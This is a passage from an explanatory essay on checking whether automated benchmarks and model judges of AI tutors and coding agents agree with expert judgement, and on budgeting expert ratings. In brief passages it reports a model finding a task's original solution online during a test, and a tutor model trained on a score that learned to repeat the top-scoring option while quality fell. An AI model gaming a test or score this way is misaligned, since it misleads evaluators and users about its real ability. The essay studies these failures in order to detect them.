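A correlation of 0.9 across all 97 models would therefore fall to about 0.2 among the top ten. An exam that is excellent for sorting small models that run on a laptop could be close to useless for choosing among the best commercial ones.

### The teaching exam and the educators

The Pedagogy Benchmark shares several models with Google's two tutoring evaluations, so a rough check is possible. Neither team made the comparison, so the correlations below are calculated from their separate published tables. Models with the same name may be different versions.

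The 2024 evaluation compared LearnLM with three rivals. Its preference figures are average strengths of preference on a seven-point scale, not win rates.

| Model | Exam score | Educators' preference for LearnLM over it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.3% | +31% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 77.3% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9% | +13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 73.1% | +11% |

GPT-4o answered 704 of the 899 questions correctly and LearnLM 695, a difference well within the exam's margin of error. The educators who read the transcripts clearly preferred LearnLM. Their preference for it was weakest over Claude and strongest over GPT-4o, which suggests a ranking of LearnLM, Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o.

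Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is calculated from the difference d between each model's two ranks:

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

The differences in rank are 3 for GPT-4o, 1 for LearnLM, 0 for Gemini and 2 for Claude. The sum of their squares is 14, so the rank correlation is 1 − 84/60, or −0.4. With only four models, this correlation means very little. The consequence of a wrong choice is more informative, because a school that chose its tutor by exam score alone would have bought the one that educators liked least.

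One result does favour the exam. LearnLM, which Google made by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro extra training in tutoring, scored 3.5 points higher than the original model. The exam may have measured some of what the educators noticed, but it can't have measured all of it, because GPT-4o scored about the same as LearnLM.

The educators' comments suggest that the exam missed whether a tutor gives away answers, which questions with single-letter answers can't show. In a sample of explanations from the people who played the learners, 34% of those favouring LearnLM and 19% of those favouring a rival mentioned this, according to *LearnLM*.

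In May 2025 Google compared five models in its arena for learning, four of which also have exam scores. Google ran other automated tests on all five. In one, the models used a rubric to mark 2,000 short answers from pupils in Ghana. In another, from Khan Academy, they had to tell whether a pupil's maths was right.

| Model | Experts' rank as a tutor | Teaching exam | Marking short answers | Checking maths |
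|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 88.8% | 84.1% | 87.4% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 | – | 84.1% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3= | 85.4% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| o3 | 3= | 87.9% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 78.3% | 76.3% | 78.4% |

This time the exam's ranking closely matches the arena's, with a rank correlation of 0.95 over the four models they share. The correlation is also 0.95 for marking short answers, and 0.67 for checking maths. A school that used any of these tests would have picked the experts' favourite, except in one case, where the experts' top two models tied for first on the test.

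However, the exam ranked its four models in order of release date, from May 2025 for Gemini back to August 2024 for GPT-4o, so ranking them by date alone would have matched the experts equally well. (In the 2024 comparison, release dates had a correlation of 0.4 with the educators' order, against the exam's −0.4.) The evidence for marking short answers is slightly stronger because it covers all five models. But because of the ties, 4 of the 120 possible orders would match the experts this well. Doubling that proportion for a two-sided test gives 6.7%, just above the 5% level.

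The maths test also shows the problem with mixing strong and weak models. Its scores correlate positively with the expert ratings because the same models came first and last of the five on both. Among the other three, ChatGPT-4o had the lowest maths score but the highest expert rating.

Versions and settings matter a lot in such small comparisons. The table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's exam score with extended reasoning, which the arena also used. Without it, Claude scored 76.8%, below GPT-4o, and the exam's correlation would have been 0.63. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nearly four points more than the June version that Google's educators saw, enough to move it from fourth place to third in the first table. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* treats GPT-4o and ChatGPT-4o as separate models, and the experts ranked GPT-4o last and ChatGPT-4o second. Using one model's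 exam score for the other would have made the exam look much worse than it is.

### Code that passes its tests

Software has better evidence, because programmers write automated tests to check whether code works, and a benchmark can reuse them to score a model. But maintainers want more than working code, because they also have to read it, document it and change it later.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reports a small comparison of automated tests with expert review in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed all the original programmers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. The reviewers estimated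 that these four would take 26 minutes each to fix, on tasks that had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours on average.

Four submissions is a very small sample. If half of all code that passes the automated test were acceptable, all four would still fail review one time in 16. The reviewers also weren't the projects' own maintainers.

A larger study fixed both problems. METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, and recruited four maintainers from three of the projects it covers. The maintainers reviewed 296 pieces of code by five models and 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human solutions, so METR counted a model with a 34% approval rate as reaching half the human standard.

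After this adjustment, approval rates were still 24 points lower than test scores on average, and maintainers would have turned away about half of the code that passed. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Nearly a third of the apparent gap therefore came from the reviewers' strictness or inconsistency, and METR would have blamed it on the models if it hadn't included human work. (The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally hard on both kinds of code. They may have recognised some of the human solutions, which would make the models look worse by comparison.)

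Maintainers also looked at 31 submissions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem for which the tests had rejected acceptable code. On this benchmark, failing the tests is strong evidence that code is unacceptable, although passing them is only weak evidence that it is acceptable. Other benchmarks may have stricter tests. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real projects can be too strict, because their authors wrote them to check one particular change, not to accept every valid solution.

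It is less clear how well the tests rank models. The table shows how many of the 95 sampled problems each model's code passed.

| Model | Problems passed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 |

The maintainers also found a large improvement from Claude 3.5 to 3.7. Claude Opus 4 then passed the tests on nine more problems than Claude 3.7, but the maintainers approved hardly any more of its solutions, because much of the extra working code was badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added only three more passes, and most of its improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. GPT-5 had one more pass than Claude Opus 4, although METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker. As with the teaching exam, the automated scores distinguish models that differ widely in ability but can mislead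 when models are close.

Approval rates also seemed to rise more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, which would mean the test is getting less trustworthy. METR rightly treats this as weak evidence. The standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release. In one of the three projects, approval rates rose faster than test scores.

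All five models are old, and each had only one attempt, without the chance a human programmer would have to respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults. The 24-point difference therefore shouldn't be used to correct a current model's score. The same kind of error probably still occurs with current models, because a test of whether code works doesn't measure whether anyone would want to maintain it.

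### How a valid test goes wrong

A test that passes its check can later stop working, even if nobody changes a question.

The most common reason is saturation. In April 2024 the best model on the Pedagogy Benchmark scored 77%. By June 2025 a model that cost 150 times less scored 82%, and the best model scored 89%. As scores approach 100%, the differences between models depend on a handful of questions, some of which have faulty answer keys. If 2% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%, and a model that scores higher must have matched some of the wrong keys. Saturation depends on which models the tester compares, but Lelièvre and colleagues expect even small models that run offline to reach it soon.

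Contamination is harder to detect. Suppose a model would get 80% of the exam right and has memorised a random fifth of the questions. It will score 80% plus a fifth of the remaining 20%, or 84%. Those four points are more than the gap on the exam between LearnLM and the model Google built it from. Lelièvre and colleagues think their own results are uncontaminated, because the original exam papers were in Spanish and had no answers attached. But they published the translated questions with the answers in 2025, so later models may have been trained on them. They sensibly ask users not to post examples online, but they can't enforce this.

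Models with internet access may also find the answers during the test. In its 2025 study, METR excluded runs in which Claude had found the original programmer's solution online. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) reports that OpenAI warned that contamination was a growing problem for SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

Evaluators can check for contamination by writing new questions and running both old and recent models on them. Suppose models released before the exam's publication average 80% on the old questions and 78% on the new ones, so the new questions are about two points harder. If a recent model scores 92% on the old questions and 82% on the new ones, two points of the ten-point drop are due to difficulty, and the other eight suggest memorisation.

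Changing the judge can also make a test's results misleading. Khan Academy's maths benchmark originally used GPT-4 Turbo to judge whether a tutor had correctly accepted or rejected a pupil's work. For the results above, Google replaced it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then came first, 1.6 points ahead of Claude. The decision was fairly simple, so any bias towards its own answers may have been slight. But anyone comparing the old and new scores could mistake the effect of changing the judge for progress in tutoring.

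### Training towards the score

The most troubling kind of decay occurs when developers train a model to do well on the test. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, tried this with a measure of how well a tutor adapts to the learner. A model reads a short description of a learner and plans five activities. For each activity it makes five choices, such as how much support to give, and each choice has four options. Tables based on theories of learning score each choice from −1 to +1 for that learner, and the plan's score is the average across all 25 choices.

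The researchers scored plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro for 2,000 invented learners. They then trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on the highest-scoring choices for 589 of those learners, including the 30 whose plans had scored worst. The average score for these 30 rose from +0.05 to +0.42. But when 31 people with education degrees rated the plans without knowing what had changed, the average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Their ratings of eight unaltered plans hardly changed.

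The reason is that the measure scores each activity separately and assumes that the learner never changes. If one option scores 0.8 and the next best 0.5, choosing the first option five times gives the highest average. The trained model did this in every plan, including those for 200 learners it hadn't seen. A teacher would reduce support as the learner improved. When commenting on a plan's weakest part, raters complained of monotony in about a fifth to a quarter of cases for the new plans and almost never for the old ones.

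The average also hid a failure on the quality the measure was meant to capture. The type of mental task was one of the five choices, and the trained model picked the same type for all 200 new learners. Its score on that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04 while its overall score rose.

Some of the drop in ratings probably had a cause other than repetition. During training, the researchers paired each choice with a stock phrase. The model reproduced these phrases almost word for word, so its plans no longer mentioned the learner, which the raters may have disliked as much as the repetition. No one rated the plans Qwen wrote before its training, although the researchers found them very similar to Gemini's in score and variety.

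Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a valid measure can be a bad training target. Their argument about averages supports this, but their experiment doesn't quite, because the measure was not a good predictor of expert ratings even before the training. Its correlation with them was then −0.15, and educators rated the lowest-scoring plans as highly as the highest-scoring ones. That result is hard to interpret, since 90% of the ratings were 4 or 5, which left little room for any correlation. The researchers sensibly recommend including some deliberately bad work when checking a measure, so that raters use more of the scale.

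They also tried repairing the measure by assuming that the learner progresses over the five activities. The trained model's advantage fell from 0.37 to 0.07, but it still scored higher. Having people look at high-scoring answers may therefore be more reliable than adding the missing feature to the score. Their simplest recommendation is to publish an example of an answer that gets a perfect score. Anyone who saw that a plan could get one by repeating the same activity five times would know not to train on the score.

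This can happen even if a developer never trains on the test directly. A company that tries 50 versions of a tutor and releases the highest-scoring one is also selecting for whatever the test wrongly rewards.

### When to check again

The table lists some signs that a test is losing its value, with a cheap way to investigate each.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The leading scores lie within the margin of error | Saturation | Add harder tasks, or use experts to compare the leaders |
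| A new model does much better on old public tasks than on new ones | Contamination | Run older models on both sets |
| All the scores move at once | A new judge or scoring script | Mark saved answers both ways |
| Scores rise while answers get longer or more repetitive | Training towards the score | Have experts compare new work with old |

Testers can see the last sign only if they record measures that don't count towards the score, such as length, repetition and how often an answer refers to the user's own situation. Developers have less reason to train on these measures, which also cost almost nothing to compute.

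Experts should recheck the test after any change to its tasks, judge or instructions, and whenever a model scores higher than every model in the previous check. Nobody has compared scores in that higher range with expert opinion, and this is where training towards the score makes scores misleading. If neither happens, a recheck every six months is reasonable. The interval is a matter of judgement, but developers release enough new models in that time to make an old check doubtful.

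The recheck can be much smaller than the original check. The tester takes the new leader and a model from the previous check, and writes down how often experts should prefer the new one if the test still works. The earlier results show what win rate to expect for a given gap in scores. If the predicted rate is 70%, about 47 independent blind comparisons will detect the preference four times in five. A sound test will fail the recheck one time in five, so a single failure is a reason to collect more ratings before discarding the test. Until those ratings are in, the tester shouldn't choose the new model on its score alone.

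## Dividing a budget between expert ratings and automatic scores

If experts rate a random sample of the answers that a model judge has scored, the tester can use their ratings both to check whether the judge is trustworthy and to correct its scores on all the other answers. The tester then has to decide how many expert ratings and how many automatic scores to buy.

### Correcting a judge with a random sample

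Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general way to combine a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions. For an average score, the estimate is

average judge score on all items + average of (expert score − judge score) on the rated items

In an invented example, an automatic judge scores 5,200 replies by an AI tutor and passes 78% of them. Teachers rate 200 of the replies, chosen at random, and pass 71%. The judge passes 80% of the same 200, nine points more than the teachers, so the estimate for all 5,200 is 78 − 9, or 69%. This is lower than the teachers' 71% because the judge's scores suggest that the 200 replies are slightly better than the rest.

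The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if the tester repeated the draw many times. Every reply has the same chance of being drawn, so the difference between the teachers' and the judge's scores in the sample is, on average, the same as the difference over all the replies. If the judge's errors raise or lower the first term, the second term offsets them on average. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation. It works with any judge, though a poor one makes the estimate less precise. It estimates the score the experts would give if they rated every reply, so it includes any mistake the experts share.

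Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on machine translation, where people had already scored every output. They hid most of the human scores and tried to estimate the difference between pairs of systems. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true difference 95% of the time, but intervals calculated from one model judge alone contained it only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from the human scores alone.

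The correction fails if the rated items aren't a random sample. If teachers skip the longest conversations, for example, the correction will only reflect the judge's errors on shorter ones. It also fails if the tester tuned the judge's instructions on the same 200 ratings, because the judge will then match the teachers better on those replies than on the other 5,000.

A correction worked out for one model may not suit another either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compared models in subjects including law and engineering. In engineering, applying the same correction to two models greatly exaggerated the difference between them with one of the judges. Correcting each model separately, using the tuned method described next, was the most consistently reliable approach. Each new model therefore needs some expert ratings of its own.

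### How much a judge is worth

The basic estimate can be worse than ignoring the judge. If the judge's scores vary as much as the experts' and the two have a correlation of 0.5, the differences between them vary as much as the experts' scores do, so the correction adds as much noise as it removes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = average expert score + λ × (average judge score on the other items − average judge score on the rated items)

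With λ = 0 the tester ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 the result is essentially the basic estimate. The best weight depends on how closely judge and experts agree, and the tester can calculate it from the rated items. With enough ratings, the tuned estimate is never less precise than the experts' average alone. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is

(SD / √n) × √(1 − r² × N / (N + n))

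where SD is the standard deviation of the experts' scores, n the number of rated items, N the number of further items that only the judge has scored, and r the correlation between judge and experts.

Suppose n is 200, N is 5,000, r is 0.7 and SD is 0.5, which is the value for yes-or-no scores when half the answers pass. The expert ratings alone would give a standard error of 0.5 / √200, or 3.5 points. Adding the judge's scores multiplies this by √(1 − 0.49 × 0.96), or 0.73, which reduces it to 2.6 points. Without the judge, the experts would have to rate 378 items to reach the same precision. In the earlier example, λ would be about 0.67 (again assuming the judge's scores vary as much as the experts'), and the estimate would be 71 + 0.67 × (78 − 80), or 69.7%.

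| Correlation between judge and experts | Standard error | Ratings it would take without the judge |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 3.5 points | 200 |
| 0.3 | 3.4 points | 219 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 points | 263 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 points | 378 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 points | 904 |

The benefit depends on the square of the correlation, so a judge with a correlation of 0.5 adds the equivalent of 63 ratings and one with 0.7 adds 178. More judge scores would hardly help, because even an unlimited number with a correlation of 0.7 would make 200 ratings as informative as only 392.

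Most studies of judges report agreement instead of correlation. If half the answers pass and the judge is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, the correlation is twice the agreement minus 1. The median agreement in the review of medical judges, 83%, then corresponds to a correlation of 0.66. The 66% agreement of GDPval's automated grader corresponds to 0.32 (ignoring ties), which would make 200 expert ratings worth about 222. When most answers pass, agreement is even less informative, because chance alone produces much of it.

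To compare two models, the tester applies the same method to the difference between their scores on each task. Gao and colleagues show that, with plenty of judge scores, the share of expert ratings saved roughly equals the square of the correlation between the experts' score differences and the judge's. The tester therefore needs about half as many expert ratings if the correlation is 0.7, and about a quarter fewer if it is 0.5. The correlation may be lower for differences than for single scores, so the tester should calculate it separately.

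Both models should answer the same tasks. In the six translation datasets, using different tasks for each system raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average. Gao and colleagues also found that the usual significance test can produce too many false positives when there are few ratings. They recommend a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two systems' labels on each task many times and counts how often this produces a gap as large as the observed one.

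### How many items experts should rate

Since the variance of the basic estimate has one part that shrinks with expert ratings and another that shrinks with judge scores, there is a best way to split a fixed budget between them:

expert-rated items / judged items = (SD of the differences / SD of the judge's scores) × √(cost of a judge score / cost of an expert rating)

Because the split depends on the square root of the price ratio, it changes less than the prices do. Suppose a judge score costs 5 cents and an expert rating costs $20, a ratio of 1 to 400. The square root of that ratio is 1/20, so if the two standard deviations are about equal, the tester should buy one expert rating for every 20 judge scores. A budget of $4,200 would then pay for 200 expert ratings and 4,000 judge scores.

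Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived a similar rule, in which the share of judged items that experts should also rate is

√((cost of a judge score / cost of an expert rating) × MSE / (variance of the experts' scores − MSE))

MSE is the average squared difference between the judge's scores and the experts' ratings. The two rules agree when the judge is calibrated, meaning that experts pass, for example, 70% of the answers it gives a 70% chance of passing. The variance of the judge's scores then equals the variance of the experts' ratings minus the MSE. For a calibrated judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.7 with expert ratings that have an SD of 0.5, the MSE is 0.1275, the variance of the judge's scores is 0.1225, and both rules give 5.1%.

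A judge that gives only yes or no isn't calibrated in this sense. For such a judge with the same correlation, the rules give 3.9% and 6.1%. The choice between them matters little, because doubling or halving the best ratio in this example raises the variance by only about 2%. A rough guess at the correlation is therefore enough for planning. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for more careful planning.

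It is important to count the full cost of a judge score, including whatever the tester pays to create another judged item. If an expert paid $50 an hour spends an hour writing a rubric for each task, and the tester uses it to judge eight models, each judged answer costs over $6. When judge scores and expert ratings have a correlation of 0.7, a calibrated judge saves money only if another judged item costs less than about a sixth of an expert rating. At a correlation of 0.5, the threshold is a fourteenth. If an expert rating costs $20, a $6 judged answer is too expensive in both cases, and the tester would do better to spend the whole budget on ratings unless the rubrics will be reused for later models.

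Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues also tested their approach on real data. A version that chose which items to send to the expensive rater estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 with a typical error of five points, using about 40% of the usual budget. However, the expensive rater was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small model trained to imitate it. The researchers had also estimated the method's settings from comparisons between other models, and the gains were smaller when they used the first 200 ratings for this instead. Professionals' ratings are harder to predict, so a tester who uses them will probably save less.

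### The factor-of-two limit

Automatic judges help least with the models that testers most want to evaluate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased method of correcting its scores can reduce the number of expert ratings needed by more than half. In that case, 200 expert ratings combined with the judge's scores give an estimate no more precise than 400 expert ratings alone.

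An automatic judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades can at most double the information gained from expert ratings, because a good model makes few mistakes and the judge makes at least as many of its own. Suppose that a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. The most useful judge would catch all 100 of the model's mistakes and wrongly reject 100 good answers. Half of its rejections would be false, and its squared correlation with the experts would be 0.44. Combined with its scores, 200 expert ratings would be as informative as 360 expert ratings alone. If the judge instead missed 50 mistakes and rejected 50 good answers, the 200 ratings would be as informative as about 250. A judge that missed all 100 mistakes would pass every answer and add no information. As the model improves, the best case approaches a factor of two.

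The proof assumes yes-or-no scores and a random sample of rated items. "No more accurate" means the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at its task. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to the tuned method with judges that give probabilities. They also show how a better judge raises the limit. With a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model, each expert rating could be worth up to four expert ratings.

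The measurements agreed with the theory. When GPT-4 judged six chatbots' answers, the best possible gain was always below a factor of two. When the leading models of 2024 gave yes-or-no scores to answers on a multiple-choice exam, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when they judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. All these models are old, but the same problem recurs whenever a company releases a model that is better than the available judges.

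The limit doesn't apply where judging is much easier than doing the work, as when a doctor has written the correct dose into the rubric. Having experts write such criteria can therefore save more than having them make corrections. For an overall verdict on a legal memo or a tutoring session, it is safer to budget for a saving of well under half, because the judge has to know what good work looks like.

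### Choosing which items experts rate

A tester can get a more precise estimate from the same number of expert ratings by using the judge's scores to choose which answers the experts rate. The simplest method is to group answers with similar judge scores, have experts rate the same share of each group, and weight the results by group size. Suppose a judge gives 600 of 1,000 answers a high score, 300 a middling one and 100 a low one. Experts rate a random fifth of each group and pass 90%, 60% and 20% of the answers they rate, respectively. The estimated overall pass rate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%. This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate, because the judge's scores are used only to form the groups.

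In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared this method with more elaborate ones on four sets of human ratings. After they divided the answers into ten groups, the best correction of the kind described above, with weights fixed in advance, reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Grouping and correcting largely use the same information, so their savings don't simply add up, and a tester can choose the simpler method.

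A more ambitious approach is to send experts the items on which the judge is least certain. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) introduced an unbiased version of this approach and reports needing over 80% fewer ratings in its experiments. Every item must have some chance of selection, and the tester divides each difference between the expert's and the judge's scores by that chance. If an item had a 2% chance of selection, the difference is therefore multiplied by 50.

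This works well if the judge's measures of uncertainty show where it is likely to be wrong. But if the judge is confident and mistaken about an answer, and that answer is among the few confident ones that experts rate, that single rating shifts the estimate for a set of 5,000 by a percentage point. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, showed that with poor measures of uncertainty, the method can be less precise than choosing items for experts at random. They propose mixing the two methods, relying more on random selection when the measures look unreliable. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address the same weakness by learning a selection rule from the data.

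Choosing which items experts rate can bias the estimate if some items have no chance of being chosen. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a method that selects the items on which the model is least confident. Suppose that a judge scores a difficult tenth of the answers 20 points too high and the rest accurately, so that its average error is two points. If experts rate only the difficult tenth, the usual correction subtracts 20 points from the average score instead of two. The estimate is then 18 points too low, and having experts rate more of the difficult answers won't fix it.

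Using early ratings to decide where to buy more can also make confidence intervals unreliable. When Liu and colleagues pooled the early and later ratings from such a procedure, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. They also found that a method with smaller errors on individual systems didn't always choose the best system more often. A tester who wants to pick a model should therefore test a selection method on old data and count how often it picks the best one.

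Some bias may be acceptable when the tester can afford only a few dozen ratings. To estimate how well an automated judge agrees with experts, Unell and colleagues draw 20 random sets of items and keep the one in which the judge agrees with other models about as much as it does over the whole collection. Experts then rate that set. The estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, but its average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection. In their medical example, 25 ratings chosen this way were as accurate as 50 chosen at random, which would save $1,041.67 if each rating took five minutes at $500 an hour. These gains are averages over many trials, and the method beat random selection in only 54% of individual trials.

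Experts looking for dangerous answers should still read the ones that seem most suspicious. These answers will be worse than the rest, so the tester should keep their ratings out of the average or weight them to account for their chance of selection.

### A plan for choosing among twelve models

Suppose a group of schools has $50,000 to spend on choosing one of twelve models as a maths tutor. All the prices, times and probabilities in this plan are assumptions, including teachers' pay of $50 an hour.

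| Stage | Models | What the schools pay for | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 12 | Runs at $10 each, and 8 hours for a teacher to read failed answers | $520 |
| Rubric with a corrected judge | 8 | 40 hours to write the rubric, 1,200 teacher ratings at $5, and 9,200 answers with judge scores at 10 cents | $8,920 |
| Expert comparison | 2 | 194 pairs of conversations at $87.50 | $16,975 |
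| Trial with pupils | 1 | 300 pupils at $60 | $18,000 |
| Reserve | | Recruitment, discarded work and extra ratings | $5,585 |

Before the exam eliminates the four lowest-scoring models, a teacher reads a sample of their wrong answers in case a model failed because of its formatting or settings.

The remaining eight models reply to the same 1,150 messages from pupils. One rubric covers every message, which keeps the cost of each additional judged reply at 10 cents. Teachers rate the replies to a random 150 of the messages, at six minutes per reply. Under the allocation rule, the best number is about 144 ratings for every 1,000 further judge scores, so 150 is close. With a correlation of 0.7 between the teachers' ratings and the judge's scores, combining them gives each model a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.1 for the teachers' ratings alone. The schools calculate a separate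 correction for each model and keep the top two.

For the expert comparison, one teacher spends an hour playing the same pupil with both finalists, and another spends 45 minutes reading and rating the two conversations. As calculated earlier, 194 independent comparisons are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 60% win rate.

In the trial, 150 pupils use the winner and 150 get their usual help, with a maths test before and after. If scores on the two tests correlate at 0.7, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about 0.23 standard deviations. The trial can't show whether the other finalist would have been better. If the true difference between the finalists were 0.05 standard deviations, detecting it would take more than 3,000 pupils in each group.

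The plan spends most of its money on models that have passed the cheap stages, so a mistake in those stages is expensive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's much lower score on the teaching exam without extended reasoning suggests that a model's settings alone could cause such a mistake.

An uncorrected judge can even rank the models in reverse order. Suppose it marks 100 yes-or-no maths questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 80 of its own answers are correct. Model A answers the same 80 questions correctly and four more, and Model B answers the same 80 and 12 more. The judge marks the additional correct answers as wrong, and marks the models' wrong answers as correct because they match its own. It gives A 96% and B 88%, although the true scores are 84% and 92%. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always occurs on yes-or-no questions when every model correctly answers all the questions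 the judge does and more. Expert ratings would show that the judge scored A 12 points too high and B four points too low.

Even with a corrected judge, chance can eliminate the best model. If the errors for two models are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 4.4 points. A model that is really four points better than another will then score below it about 18% of the time.

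Suppose the best model has a 95% chance of getting through the exam, a 75% chance of then reaching the final two and a 90% chance of winning the comparison. Its overall chance of winning is 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.90, or 64%. Spending more on the comparison could not raise this above 71%, because in the other 29% of cases the best model is eliminated before the comparison.

The money would be better spent on advancing more models past the exam. Adding a ninth costs $865. The schools could also take three finalists for the price of two by dividing the 194 comparisons among the three pairs, about 65 for each. That is too few to establish a 60% win rate reliably, but a model with a true win rate of 60% would still come out ahead of its rival about 95% of the time. The schools have to choose a tutor whether or not the result is statistically significant, so a third finalist is probably worth more to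 them than more certainty about two.
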